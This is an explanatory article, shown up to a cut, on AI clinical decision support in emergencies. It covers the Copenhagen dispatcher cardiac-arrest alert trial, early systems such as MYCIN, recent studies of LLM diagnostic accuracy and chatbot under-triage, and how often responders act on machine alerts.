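# Can AI be trusted to give high-stakes medical instructions, and will human responders follow them?

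## What is a medical instruction from a machine?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health worker an alert, a risk score or a recommendation about a patient. Hospitals have experimented with it since the early 1970s. Emergency dispatchers and paramedics now use similar software, as do members of the public through phones and defibrillators. Some systems apply rules written by experts, others learn from past cases, and the newest use large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. In nearly every case a person still has to decide, often within seconds, what to do with the output.

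Suppose a woman calls an emergency line because her husband has nodded off in his chair and she can't wake him. She is calm and says he is snoring, so the dispatcher starts to think he has fainted or is drunk. Then the dispatcher's software displays the message "suspect cardiac arrest." The noise could be snoring, or it could be the gasping that sometimes continues for minutes after a heart has stopped. If the software is right, the woman should already be pressing on her husband's chest, but a dispatcher who acts on a false alarm will frighten her badly and tie up an ambulance.

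The call is invented, but the software exists. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested it in Copenhagen in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The program recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest for every second of conversation and put a warning on the dispatcher's main screen once that probability passed a preset threshold. The dispatcher could follow the warning or ignore it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the program did not explain how it reached its prediction. One reason to want such help anyway is that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised during the first emergency call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

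### Five forms of output

Machine outputs differ in how much they leave the person to decide, and an alert leaves a lot. It draws the dispatcher's attention to one possibility, but the dispatcher still decides whether that possibility is real and what to ask the caller next.

A risk score is a number that someone has to interpret. A triage nurse, who decides which patients a doctor should see first, might read that a patient has a 12% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse then has to decide whether 12% is high. Many alerts are risk scores with a cut-off, so someone who never met the patient has decided in advance what counts as high.

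A recommendation names an action, such as a drug and dose for an intensive care doctor to give or a hospital for a paramedic to choose. The doctor can compare it with their own plan. Paramedics have an extra constraint because a responsible doctor authorises what they and other responders may do, an arrangement called medical direction. A paramedic may therefore lack the authority to carry out a medically sound recommendation.

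Scripts also fix the order of the steps. Dispatchers read questions and resuscitation instructions from a script, and a public defibrillator plays one as recorded prompts when a bystander opens it. The person following the script carries out the steps and has to notice when they do not fit the situation.

Finally, a machine may act unless someone stops it. A fully automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm, sounds a warning and delivers the shock with no button for the bystander to press. In a hospital, an automatically controlled infusion pump can change a dose while a nurse or doctor watches. If the nurse ignores the pump, the new dose goes through, whereas a dispatcher who ignores an alert leaves the call as it was.

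An override is a person's decision either to disregard or to reverse what the software advised. Disregarding an alert takes no effort, and a computer log may not show whether a dispatcher considered the warning and rejected it or never looked at it.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) divide the field differently. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, they describe three broad arrangements, in which software assists a clinician or gives a second reading, sorts or allocates cases, or drafts something for a clinician to verify. Eighty-eight of the studies concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, while 26 concerned treatment decisions and 20 concerned screening and triage. There is much less research on what a paramedic will do with such software at the roadside.

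### Following advice and being right

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes for the man in the chair.

| | The dispatcher follows the alert | The dispatcher rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is right | Chest compressions start early | The arrest goes unrecognised |
| The alert is wrong | An ambulance rushes to a sleeping man | The ambulance stays free for another call |

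Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, which leads people to follow wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is at least as accurate as a person's, which leads people to disregard correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

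An override rate is therefore not very informative on its own. Suppose that software answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets 90 of them right. A nurse who always follows it will also get 90 right. A second nurse overrides ten answers more or less at random. On average, nine of those ten were correct, so this nurse gets 82 right. A third nurse overrides exactly the ten wrong answers and gets all 100 right. The second and third nurses have the same override rate, but only the third can tell good advice from bad, and being in charge does not guarantee that a professional has this skill.

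It also isn't always obvious which advice was right. Hospital records will eventually show whether the man in the chair had a cardiac arrest, but nobody can see what a different drug dose would have done to the same patient. Researchers therefore usually judge dosing advice against guidelines or the opinions of a panel of experts, who sometimes disagree.

A further complication is that people often agree with the machine before they have seen its advice. A dispatcher who had already recognised the arrest "follows" the alert without being influenced by it in the least. To measure influence, experimenters ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final answer. The usual summary is the weight of advice:

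weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a doctor plans to give a drug that raises blood pressure at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The software recommends 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved 0.05 of the 0.20 between the original plan and the recommendation, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor did not move, and a weight of 1 means the doctor fully adopted the advice. The weight is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if the doctor overshoots it. It is undefined when the original plan and the advice are the same, because the formula then divides by zero. The weight also doesn't measure the quality of the advice, so 0.25 would be too high if a dose of 0.30 would have harmed the patient.

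Weight of advice measures behaviour rather than trust, which is an attitude. Strong and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on expectations about how the system will perform. Of the 57 studies in their review that measured trust explicitly, 41 did so mainly by asking people about it. These answers are useful, but a doctor can report considerable trust in a system and still override it when treating a patient.

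### How often an alert is true

People often confuse three measures of an alert's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of non-cases that do not. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, which is what a dispatcher with a warning on the screen needs to know.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 emergency calls, 100 concern a cardiac arrest. Software with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% would catch 85 of the arrests and miss 15. It would also raise a false alert in 3% of the other 9,900 calls, which is 297. Dispatchers would see 382 alerts, of which 85 are true, so the positive predictive value is 22%. Nearly four in five alerts would be false despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because calls without an arrest are so much more common than calls with one.

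These invented figures are close to real ones. Blomberg and colleagues studied 169,049 calls in Copenhagen, of which 0.7% were cardiac arrests. They measured a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, and 17.8% of the alerts were correct.

The general formula uses the prevalence, meaning the share of all calls that are true cases:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

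The chance that any given call was a cardiac arrest was 1% before the alert and 22% after it, which is an excellent reason for the dispatcher to ask the caller how the patient is breathing. But a dispatcher who gets three or four false alerts for every true one may stop asking. This decline in attention after many false or unimportant alerts is called alert fatigue.

Prevalence also explains how the same software can do well in one place and badly in another. Suppose it screens only calls about unconscious patients, and 1,000 in every 10,000 of these are arrests. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it now raises 850 true alerts and 270 false ones, so 76% of its alerts are true.

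### Two early systems

This dependence on the local mix of patients was a problem for one of the first diagnostic programs to reach working hospitals. In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a system for acute abdominal pain, which may mean appendicitis but often means nothing serious. It took the patient's symptoms and examination findings, applied Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence) and returned a probability for each of seven diagnoses. In a trial with 304 patients, the computer's leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw the patient. The doctors did not see the computer's answer, so the trial tested the program's accuracy but not whether it would help anyone. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested that in eight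 centres with 16,737 patients. After the system arrived, the accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, though by too little to exclude chance. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and some of the improvement came from the structured paper form on which doctors recorded their findings. Where doctors received only the form, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8%, so the form accounted for more than half of the gain.

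Later evidence was less favourable to the Leeds system. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, ran the program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals and found it right in 48–59% of them, compared with 65% for the clinicians. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006) found that such tools were considerably more accurate at the site that developed them than elsewhere. The review's one randomised trial of patient outcomes, with 5,193 patients, showed fewer hospital admissions among patients whose doctors had decision support, but no evidence of a difference in burst appendices. The review also judged a paper checklist likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, attributes part of the difficulty of moving the program to hospitals receiving different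 mixes of patients, which altered the starting probabilities, and to their doctors using the same clinical terms differently. The desktop version also took five minutes a case, which Hasman considered far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely a year later. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed the people involved and blamed weak support from consultants, the negative attitude of junior doctors and too little clerical help.

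MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began in 1972, was never used on hospital wards. It questioned a doctor at a keyboard about a patient with a serious infection and then recommended antibiotics. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that it could also explain its recommendations and answer questions about its reasoning. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases. The test was an early form of what researchers now call a vignette study, in which participants make decisions about patients described in writing, although those patients are usually invented and these were real. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford specialists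 and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN therefore compared well with specialists in their own field, but the test covered only ten cases and measured agreement among experts, not whether patients recovered.

MYCIN's developers nevertheless dropped the planned hospital trial. A later workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, attributes MYCIN's failure to reach practice to legal concerns and slow data entry. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the developers' own account, gives more mundane reasons, none of them legal. Most doctors were content with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour when the machine was busy.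 The developers also wanted to move on to new research. They designed their next system, which advised on chemotherapy, to replace a paper sheet that doctors already had to fill in, and cut the time at the terminal to between five and seven minutes.

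## How accurate is AI advice in emergencies?

In 1979, Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN by asking specialists to rate written advice without knowing its source, and researchers still compare computers with doctors in much the same way. The best-known recent comparison comes from a Harvard-led group that used the records of real emergency patients in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reported an early version. *Science* published the final version on 30 April 2026, under a title without the word "superhuman". Only one of the paper's several experiments used these records.

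### Seventy-six patients in Boston

The researchers randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final paper covers 76 patients (the early version had 79, with slightly different results). For each patient, they took the record as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment and on admission. The triage record held little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. The later records added medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and written scan reports.

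The researchers gave the same text to o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, and to two specialists in internal medicine. Each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers kept at most five from each list. Two other internists, both co-authors, read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists from 0 to 5 on the Bond score. A list succeeded if it scored 5, for containing the exact diagnosis, or 4, for containing something very close. Before the grading, software reduced every answer to a plain list of disease names so that the style would not reveal the source. This seems to have worked, because the graders said they couldn't tell human from machine in about 84% of cases.

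At triage, the model succeeded in diagnosing 51 patients (67.1%), while the two doctors succeeded with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%), according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79% with the fuller information available later. In one case, a patient had a blood clot in the lungs and the doctors thought the medication was failing. The model pointed to the patient's lupus, an autoimmune disease, which turned out to be the cause.

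The early version of the paper gives no significance test for these differences among the emergency patients. On admission the model was right about 62 patients and the better doctor about 60, a gap too small to be statistically significant. At triage the model led the better doctor by nine patients. Because everyone judged the same patients, the significance of that lead depends on how often one was right where the other was wrong. If the model alone was right about 13 patients and the doctor alone about 4, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. If the numbers were 20 and 11, the gap would still be nine patients, but chance would produce it about 15% of the time. The model's lead over the other doctor was larger, at 13 patients, and is harder to attribute to chance.

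Two doctors are a small sample of the profession, and neither was a specialist in emergency medicine. On admission, they differed by about seven patients, a larger gap than the one between the model and the better doctor.

"Right" here means that the diagnosis appeared somewhere on a list of up to five, but a paramedic can't treat five diseases at once. In another of the experiments, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an earlier release of the model, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The correct diagnosis was on its list in 78.3% of cases but at the top in only 52%.

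The model also did not examine any patients. It worked from records in which nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask, what to look for and what to write down. By the later stages, the record included the emergency doctor's reasoning. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at using information a physician has gathered but poor at much of the work of gathering it. He said he hears the hesitation in a patient's voice and phones other people for information. The two doctors in the experiment couldn't do these things either, so the comparison was even, but they lacked much of what a doctor normally has to work with.

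Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study* notes that the experiment had no effect on anyone's care. Neither the model nor the doctors faced any consequences for a wrong list of diagnoses. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the study cannot show how often the model would raise the alarm over someone well enough to go home.

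In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper doesn't analyze where the model fails or for whom. The 67% average would be the same even if the errors were concentrated among elderly patients or people with unusual symptoms. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey adds that such results measure the quality of reasoning, not the safety of a system. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call the experiment a proof of concept. They write that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that a precise diagnosis often comes later.

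### From a diagnosis to a decision

News reports often quote the triage result alongside two other scores, 89% for the model's treatment plans and 34% for the doctors'. These scores come from five written cases, not from the 76 patients. Twenty-five experts helped develop the scoring sheets for the cases. The doctors' scores come from an earlier randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 practising doctors answered questions about the cases between November 2023 and April 2024. Some could use GPT-4, while others had only conventional resources such as reference works and the internet. The model answered the same questions later, once per case.

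Here the difference was statistically significant. The early version of the paper gives median scores of 86% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without it. o1-preview scored an estimated 49 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from 32 to 66. That is a large margin, even with only five cases. But 89% is the share of points earned on a scoring sheet, not the share of patients who would have received the right treatment. A plan could earn most of the points and still lose the few that concerned a fatal drug interaction. The questions also ranged well beyond emergencies. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* mentions antibiotics and conversations about the end of life.

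An older study came closer to testing instructions. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 10,000 visits from emergency department records in San Francisco. Two models used the doctors' notes to judge whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. GPT-4-turbo was on average 8% less accurate than a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 24% less accurate. Both models tended to recommend more care than patients needed. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* describes the same tendency in GPT-4, which had high sensitivity but low specificity and frequently overestimated the need for admission.

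Overcautious advice can cause harm. An unnecessary admission takes a bed from someone else, and an unnecessary antibiotic can cause an allergic reaction. Still, a doctor can usually cancel a scan, and most patients survive a night in hospital that they didn't need.

Those models have since been replaced, and their successors have done much better on most tests. In the Boston experiment, o1 outperformed both the older GPT-4o and the two doctors, and on the treatment plans o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* gave emergency cases to doctors and to several versions of ChatGPT. The doctors scored 92% and the models 97–99%, but the paper finds no clear evidence that the models are better diagnosticians. With all the scores above 90%, the test had little room to show a difference.

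Microsoft tested its system, MAI-DxO, on harder cases. The system makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the panel's preferred diagnosis, and the other two watch costs and check the work. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures as about 83% against 36% on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the doctors free to look things up. In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for a nerve disorder, whereas the panel connected the patient's bleeding gums with a past stomach bypass and a diet almost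 without fruit, and tested for scurvy.

This is strong evidence that current systems can solve diagnostic puzzles that most generalists cannot. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because the journal's cases are rare and difficult, and a simulated panel can order one test after another without the patient getting worse. None of these newer comparisons repeats the San Francisco test on a large random sample of emergency visits, so it is unclear whether the bias towards over-treatment remains.

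### Chatbots that miss emergencies

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions, made the opposite error. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. In 52% of the true emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026).

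epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) but missed diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and the early stages of respiratory failure. These conditions can look moderate until shortly before the patient collapses, and advice would be useful before that point.

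Playing down the symptoms made the odds that the chatbot would recommend less urgent care almost twelve times as high (odds ratio 11.7). If it would otherwise have recommended less urgent care in 10% of cases, that ratio would raise the figure to about 57%. Real patients and their relatives often play down symptoms.

In the most troubling result, reported by DHInsights, ChatGPT Health correctly explained the danger in a case of early respiratory failure but then advised the patient to wait. The Boston study graded lists of diagnoses, so it could not have detected wrong advice that follows a correct diagnosis.

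The 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that the chatbot misses. The 960 answers came from only 60 cases, each repeated 16 times, so a few difficult cases can change the total substantially. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer suggested that the errors probably reflect the training data, which would explain a drift towards the middle of the scale. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* quotes the Harvard informatics researcher Isaac Kohane describing chatbots as "least safe at the clinical extremes".

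Other products may behave differently. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool made for physicians erred toward caution. One language model can therefore send too many people to hospital while another sends too few, and a responder who has learned to discount the first model's advice would be badly prepared for the second.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a patient-safety specialist in San Francisco, reviewed the ChatGPT Health study and a trial of laypeople using chatbots. He concluded that human clinicians still have an advantage over AI in real-world triage. This is compatible with the Boston result, because a triage nurse who can see that a patient is grey and sweating knows more than a doctor who reads the nurse's note afterwards.

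### Average accuracy and severe errors

Most of the figures so far are averages, which treat every error alike. The table compares two invented systems that each give 1,000 instructions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | 950 | 980 |
| Errors that staff can put right | 49 | 10 |
| Errors that kill or permanently injure | 1 | 10 |

System B is more accurate than System A but ten times as dangerous. A is clearly the better choice for advice on injections, but a hospital might reasonably prefer B for advice on which blood test to order next, because someone will look at the result and reconsider.

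The difference comes from the chance of catching a mistake:

expected harm from an error = chance of the error × chance that nobody corrects it in time × severity

Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are seriously wrong. If a doctor reviews them and catches nine out of ten errors, 0.2% of patients are harmed. But if a paramedic has already injected the recommended dose, it is too late to catch the error, and the full 2% are harmed. For instructions that cannot be undone, the rate and severity of the worst errors therefore matter more than average accuracy.

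The evidence for superhuman performance is much weaker for "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones a doctor must consider because overlooking them could be disastrous. Brodeur and colleagues also checked 18 teaching cases for these diagnoses. At the triage stage, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, senior doctors or residents named. It had easily beaten all three on how well it set out its reasoning.

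Some newer benchmarks measure harm directly. *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu and colleagues (2025), uses real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians judge the harm each recommendation could do by commission (advising something dangerous) or omission (leaving out something necessary). The benchmark also scores doing nothing, which is a sensible baseline because a responder who refuses advice has to do something else, and that may be worse. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on automating such judgements, summarises the benchmark's results for 20 language models and four medical search tools. Depending on the system, up to 24.6% of cases drew recommendations that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

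These were consultations between doctors, not emergencies, and the harms were potential rather than observed injuries. But the share of omissions is worrying because a responder can object to a lethal dose much more easily than to a missing instruction, especially when the rest of the advice is sensible.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm by commission and harm by omission separately. Its detailed omission scores, which run from 0 to 4 with higher scores being worse, show how an average can hide a bad failure. On ten scenarios from a group labelled "Golden Hour", emergency doctors' term for the first hour after a serious injury, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 and Claude Opus about 0.5, but all six models scored 2 or worse on one of the ten. In a separate scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts. Four of the other models scored 0.2 or less on that scenario, so current models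 could give the necessary advice. A hospital that had tested GPT-5.2 only on the Golden Hour scenarios would have missed this failure.

Small tests can miss dangerous errors. *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders in Simulated General Surgery* tested six models on three oral-examination cases. Nine graders gave 162 ratings, none of them a "critical fail", which the paper calls a meaningful safety floor. However, those ratings cover only 18 answers. A system that gave dangerous answers 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 18 answers.

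As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* independent cases turns up no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is roughly one in six for 18 answers and about 4% for 76 patients. The 4% figure assumes the model made no dangerous mistakes, which the Boston study did not count. To show that fewer than one instruction in 1,000 is severely wrong, researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without such an error. Emergency services can collect that many cases. Blomberg and colleagues tested the Copenhagen alert on far more calls, though the alert addresses only one narrow question.

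The one large emergency study of language models so far, from San Francisco, used old records and models that are now obsolete. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, in which researchers follow patients from the moment the advice arrives, and Smithsonian magazine reports that the team intends to run some. Microsoft plans to let real patients use MAI-DxO at an American medical centre, according to 凤凰网. Such trials will have to record what the staff did with the advice as well as whether it was correct, because a nurse may stop a severe error before it harms anyone, or a dispatcher may ignore a correct warning.

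## Do emergency dispatchers act on AI alerts?

Two randomised trials have measured how much dispatchers change their decisions when software advises them, with different results. In Copenhagen, the cardiac arrest alert made almost no measurable difference. In Sweden, dispatchers followed a program's advice about four times out of five, although that program was much worse at its task than the Copenhagen one.

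### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people. About 70% of its dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics, all with six weeks of extra training. The service has about 65 dispatchers, so each handles only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). Ethicists, lawyers, doctors and engineers assessed the alert for that paper, but two of the trial's own investigators also took part.

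The software used a neural network to transcribe the call and a classifier to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest from the text. A start-up built the system and trained it on Copenhagen emergency calls from 2014. An earlier version also used background sounds, since gasping is a strong clue, but passing buses and scraping chairs set off too many false alarms, so the final version used only words. The estimated probability rose if a caller confirmed that the patient was unconscious, and it could rise enough to trigger the alert if the caller then mentioned blue lips.

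The researchers introduced the system at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training. They then showed every alert for a month so that most dispatchers would see one before the trial began. Dispatchers had helped design the alert, which was conspicuous but did not block their other work.

Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. Blomberg and colleagues write that a dispatcher who heeded the alert had to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle immediately. Zicari and colleagues write that the dispatcher only had to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A dispatcher might be willing to repeat two questions on weak evidence but hesitate to send a doctor.

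The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 and included only calls that the software had flagged. A random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. A dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had flagged the call.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and then excluded 4,588 of them. Of these, 4,283 were false alerts, meaning the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no record of an arrest. The researchers also excluded repeat calls, calls forwarded by other services, arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew and calls in which someone had started resuscitation before phoning. Excluding seven-eighths of the calls after randomisation is less alarming here than it would normally be, because the researchers set the rules in advance and applied them to both groups, and only a real arrest can be recognised. However, the main result covers only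 true alerts.

Among the remaining 654 arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of the calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of the others, also not a significant difference. In both groups, about three in ten recognised arrests led to no instructions, and an alert that helps dispatchers recognise an arrest does little to solve that problem.

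### Little room for improvement

Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, roughly the software's lead over dispatchers in an earlier study of recorded calls. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests without help, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points, less than the gain the trial was designed to detect.

The starting point was so high because the trial randomised only calls that the software had flagged, and a description clear enough to trigger the software is usually clear enough for a nurse to recognise the arrest. Across all the calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests and the software flagged 85.0%. Zicari and colleagues report that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer.

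At the control group's rate, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group, but they missed 22. The alert may have helped them recognize the other eight, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A rough calculation from the counts puts the alert's effect on the recognition rate between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better (a 95% confidence interval). The trial is therefore consistent with an alert that didn't help and with one that caught most of the arrests dispatchers would otherwise have missed.

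The timing is better evidence that dispatchers paid little attention to the alerts. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds later on average, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared for those who did not see it. High baseline recognition can't explain the small difference, because an alert could have saved about 20 seconds but saved only about two. Zicari and colleagues cite evidence that each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, so saving 20 seconds would be worthwhile.

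The result calls for some caution. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts, so if the alerts taught them to recognise arrests sooner, they would have improved in the control group as well. The servers were also too small, and the software was down for a quarter of all calls, although the downtime affected calls with and without an arrest equally. The trial did not measure survival. The investigators told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have taken several centres or about eight years. Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's disappointing results were published.

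### The cost of obeying every alert

Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had treated every alert as true. Dispatchers saw the alert and still missed the arrest in only 22 of these cases. In the other 32, the software had hidden the alert from them.

These 54 arrests have to be weighed against the 4,283 false alerts. Dispatchers had sent a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the falsely flagged calls anyway, probably because many of the patients were seriously ill in some other way. Following every alert would have added 1,519 full responses, about 28 for each of the 54 arrests, and raised the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

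Whether the extra responses are worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have lived. Fewer than 10% of people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. On the generous assumption that recognition during the call raises a patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, the 54 recognitions would save five or six lives, with about 280 extra responses for each. A service with idle ambulances should accept that, but one whose patients are already queuing might lose as many lives elsewhere, especially if each response ties up a doctor.

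Zicari and colleagues argue that because the software is more sensitive than the dispatchers, letting dispatchers ignore its alerts should cause more deaths than obliging them to comply. This is right about patients in cardiac arrest, but it omits the harm to other patients who would wait longer for an ambulance, which they acknowledge in the same assessment when discussing false alerts.

The milder protocol avoids most of this conflict. If repeating the questions about consciousness and breathing took 15 seconds, doing so after all 4,283 false alerts would have used about 18 hours of dispatchers' time over 16 months. Some callers would again have mistaken gasping for breathing, so the protocol would not have found all 54 arrests, but finding even a few would easily have justified the time.

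### Why dispatchers may have ignored the alert

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and say they should have given the dispatchers more training. The trial was not designed to find out why dispatchers didn't comply, so the explanations are hypotheses.

A likely reason dispatchers disregarded alerts is that false ones outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. Each dispatcher was shown an average of about 40 alerts over the whole trial, of which about 33 were false. Most of the other seven would have added nothing to what the dispatcher already knew. Only about 30 of all the alerts shown to dispatchers concerned a cardiac arrest that someone would otherwise have missed, so more than half of the 65 dispatchers probably never saw one. Dispatchers also had no structured way to hear from ambulance crews what had happened to the patient, so one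 who wrongly ignored an alert might never have found out. Even a conscientious dispatcher would have struggled to learn from this experience that the alerts were worth acting on.

Another possibility is that dispatchers wanted reasons. The alert didn't show which words had triggered it or how confident the software was. In *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), Amann, Vetter and colleagues argue that such an alert doesn't really support a decision, because a dispatcher who disagrees with it can only follow it or not. They suggest highlighting the phrases that triggered it. However, they also cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a system and made its mistakes harder to notice.

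Zicari and colleagues add that dispatchers may have seen the alert as a check on their competence, or may have helped design one that was too easy to ignore. They wonder whether a sound would have worked better. The investigators chose not to compare individual dispatchers, partly to protect their cooperation, so it is unclear whether the ignored alerts were spread across all dispatchers or concentrated among a few.

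Dispatchers would also be right to consider the alert's weaknesses. It missed more arrests when the caller was in another room, spoke a language other than Danish or had a strong dialect, whereas some dispatchers could switch to English or German. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024), a review by Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, includes a later analysis of the arrests the software missed. In 31% of them the caller had presented a different condition, in 28% the caller had described normal breathing, and in 23% there was a language barrier. The software displayed a warning only when it detected an arrest, so the absence of a warning did not show that the patient's heart was beating.

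Juul Grabmayr and colleagues also describe a Swedish model whose mistakes overlapped less with dispatchers' mistakes. On calls from 2018, it found 6% of arrests that dispatchers had missed, while dispatchers found 4% that it had missed. The model and dispatchers could do better together than either alone, but no dispatcher saw the model's output during those calls.

### Choosing between patients in Sweden

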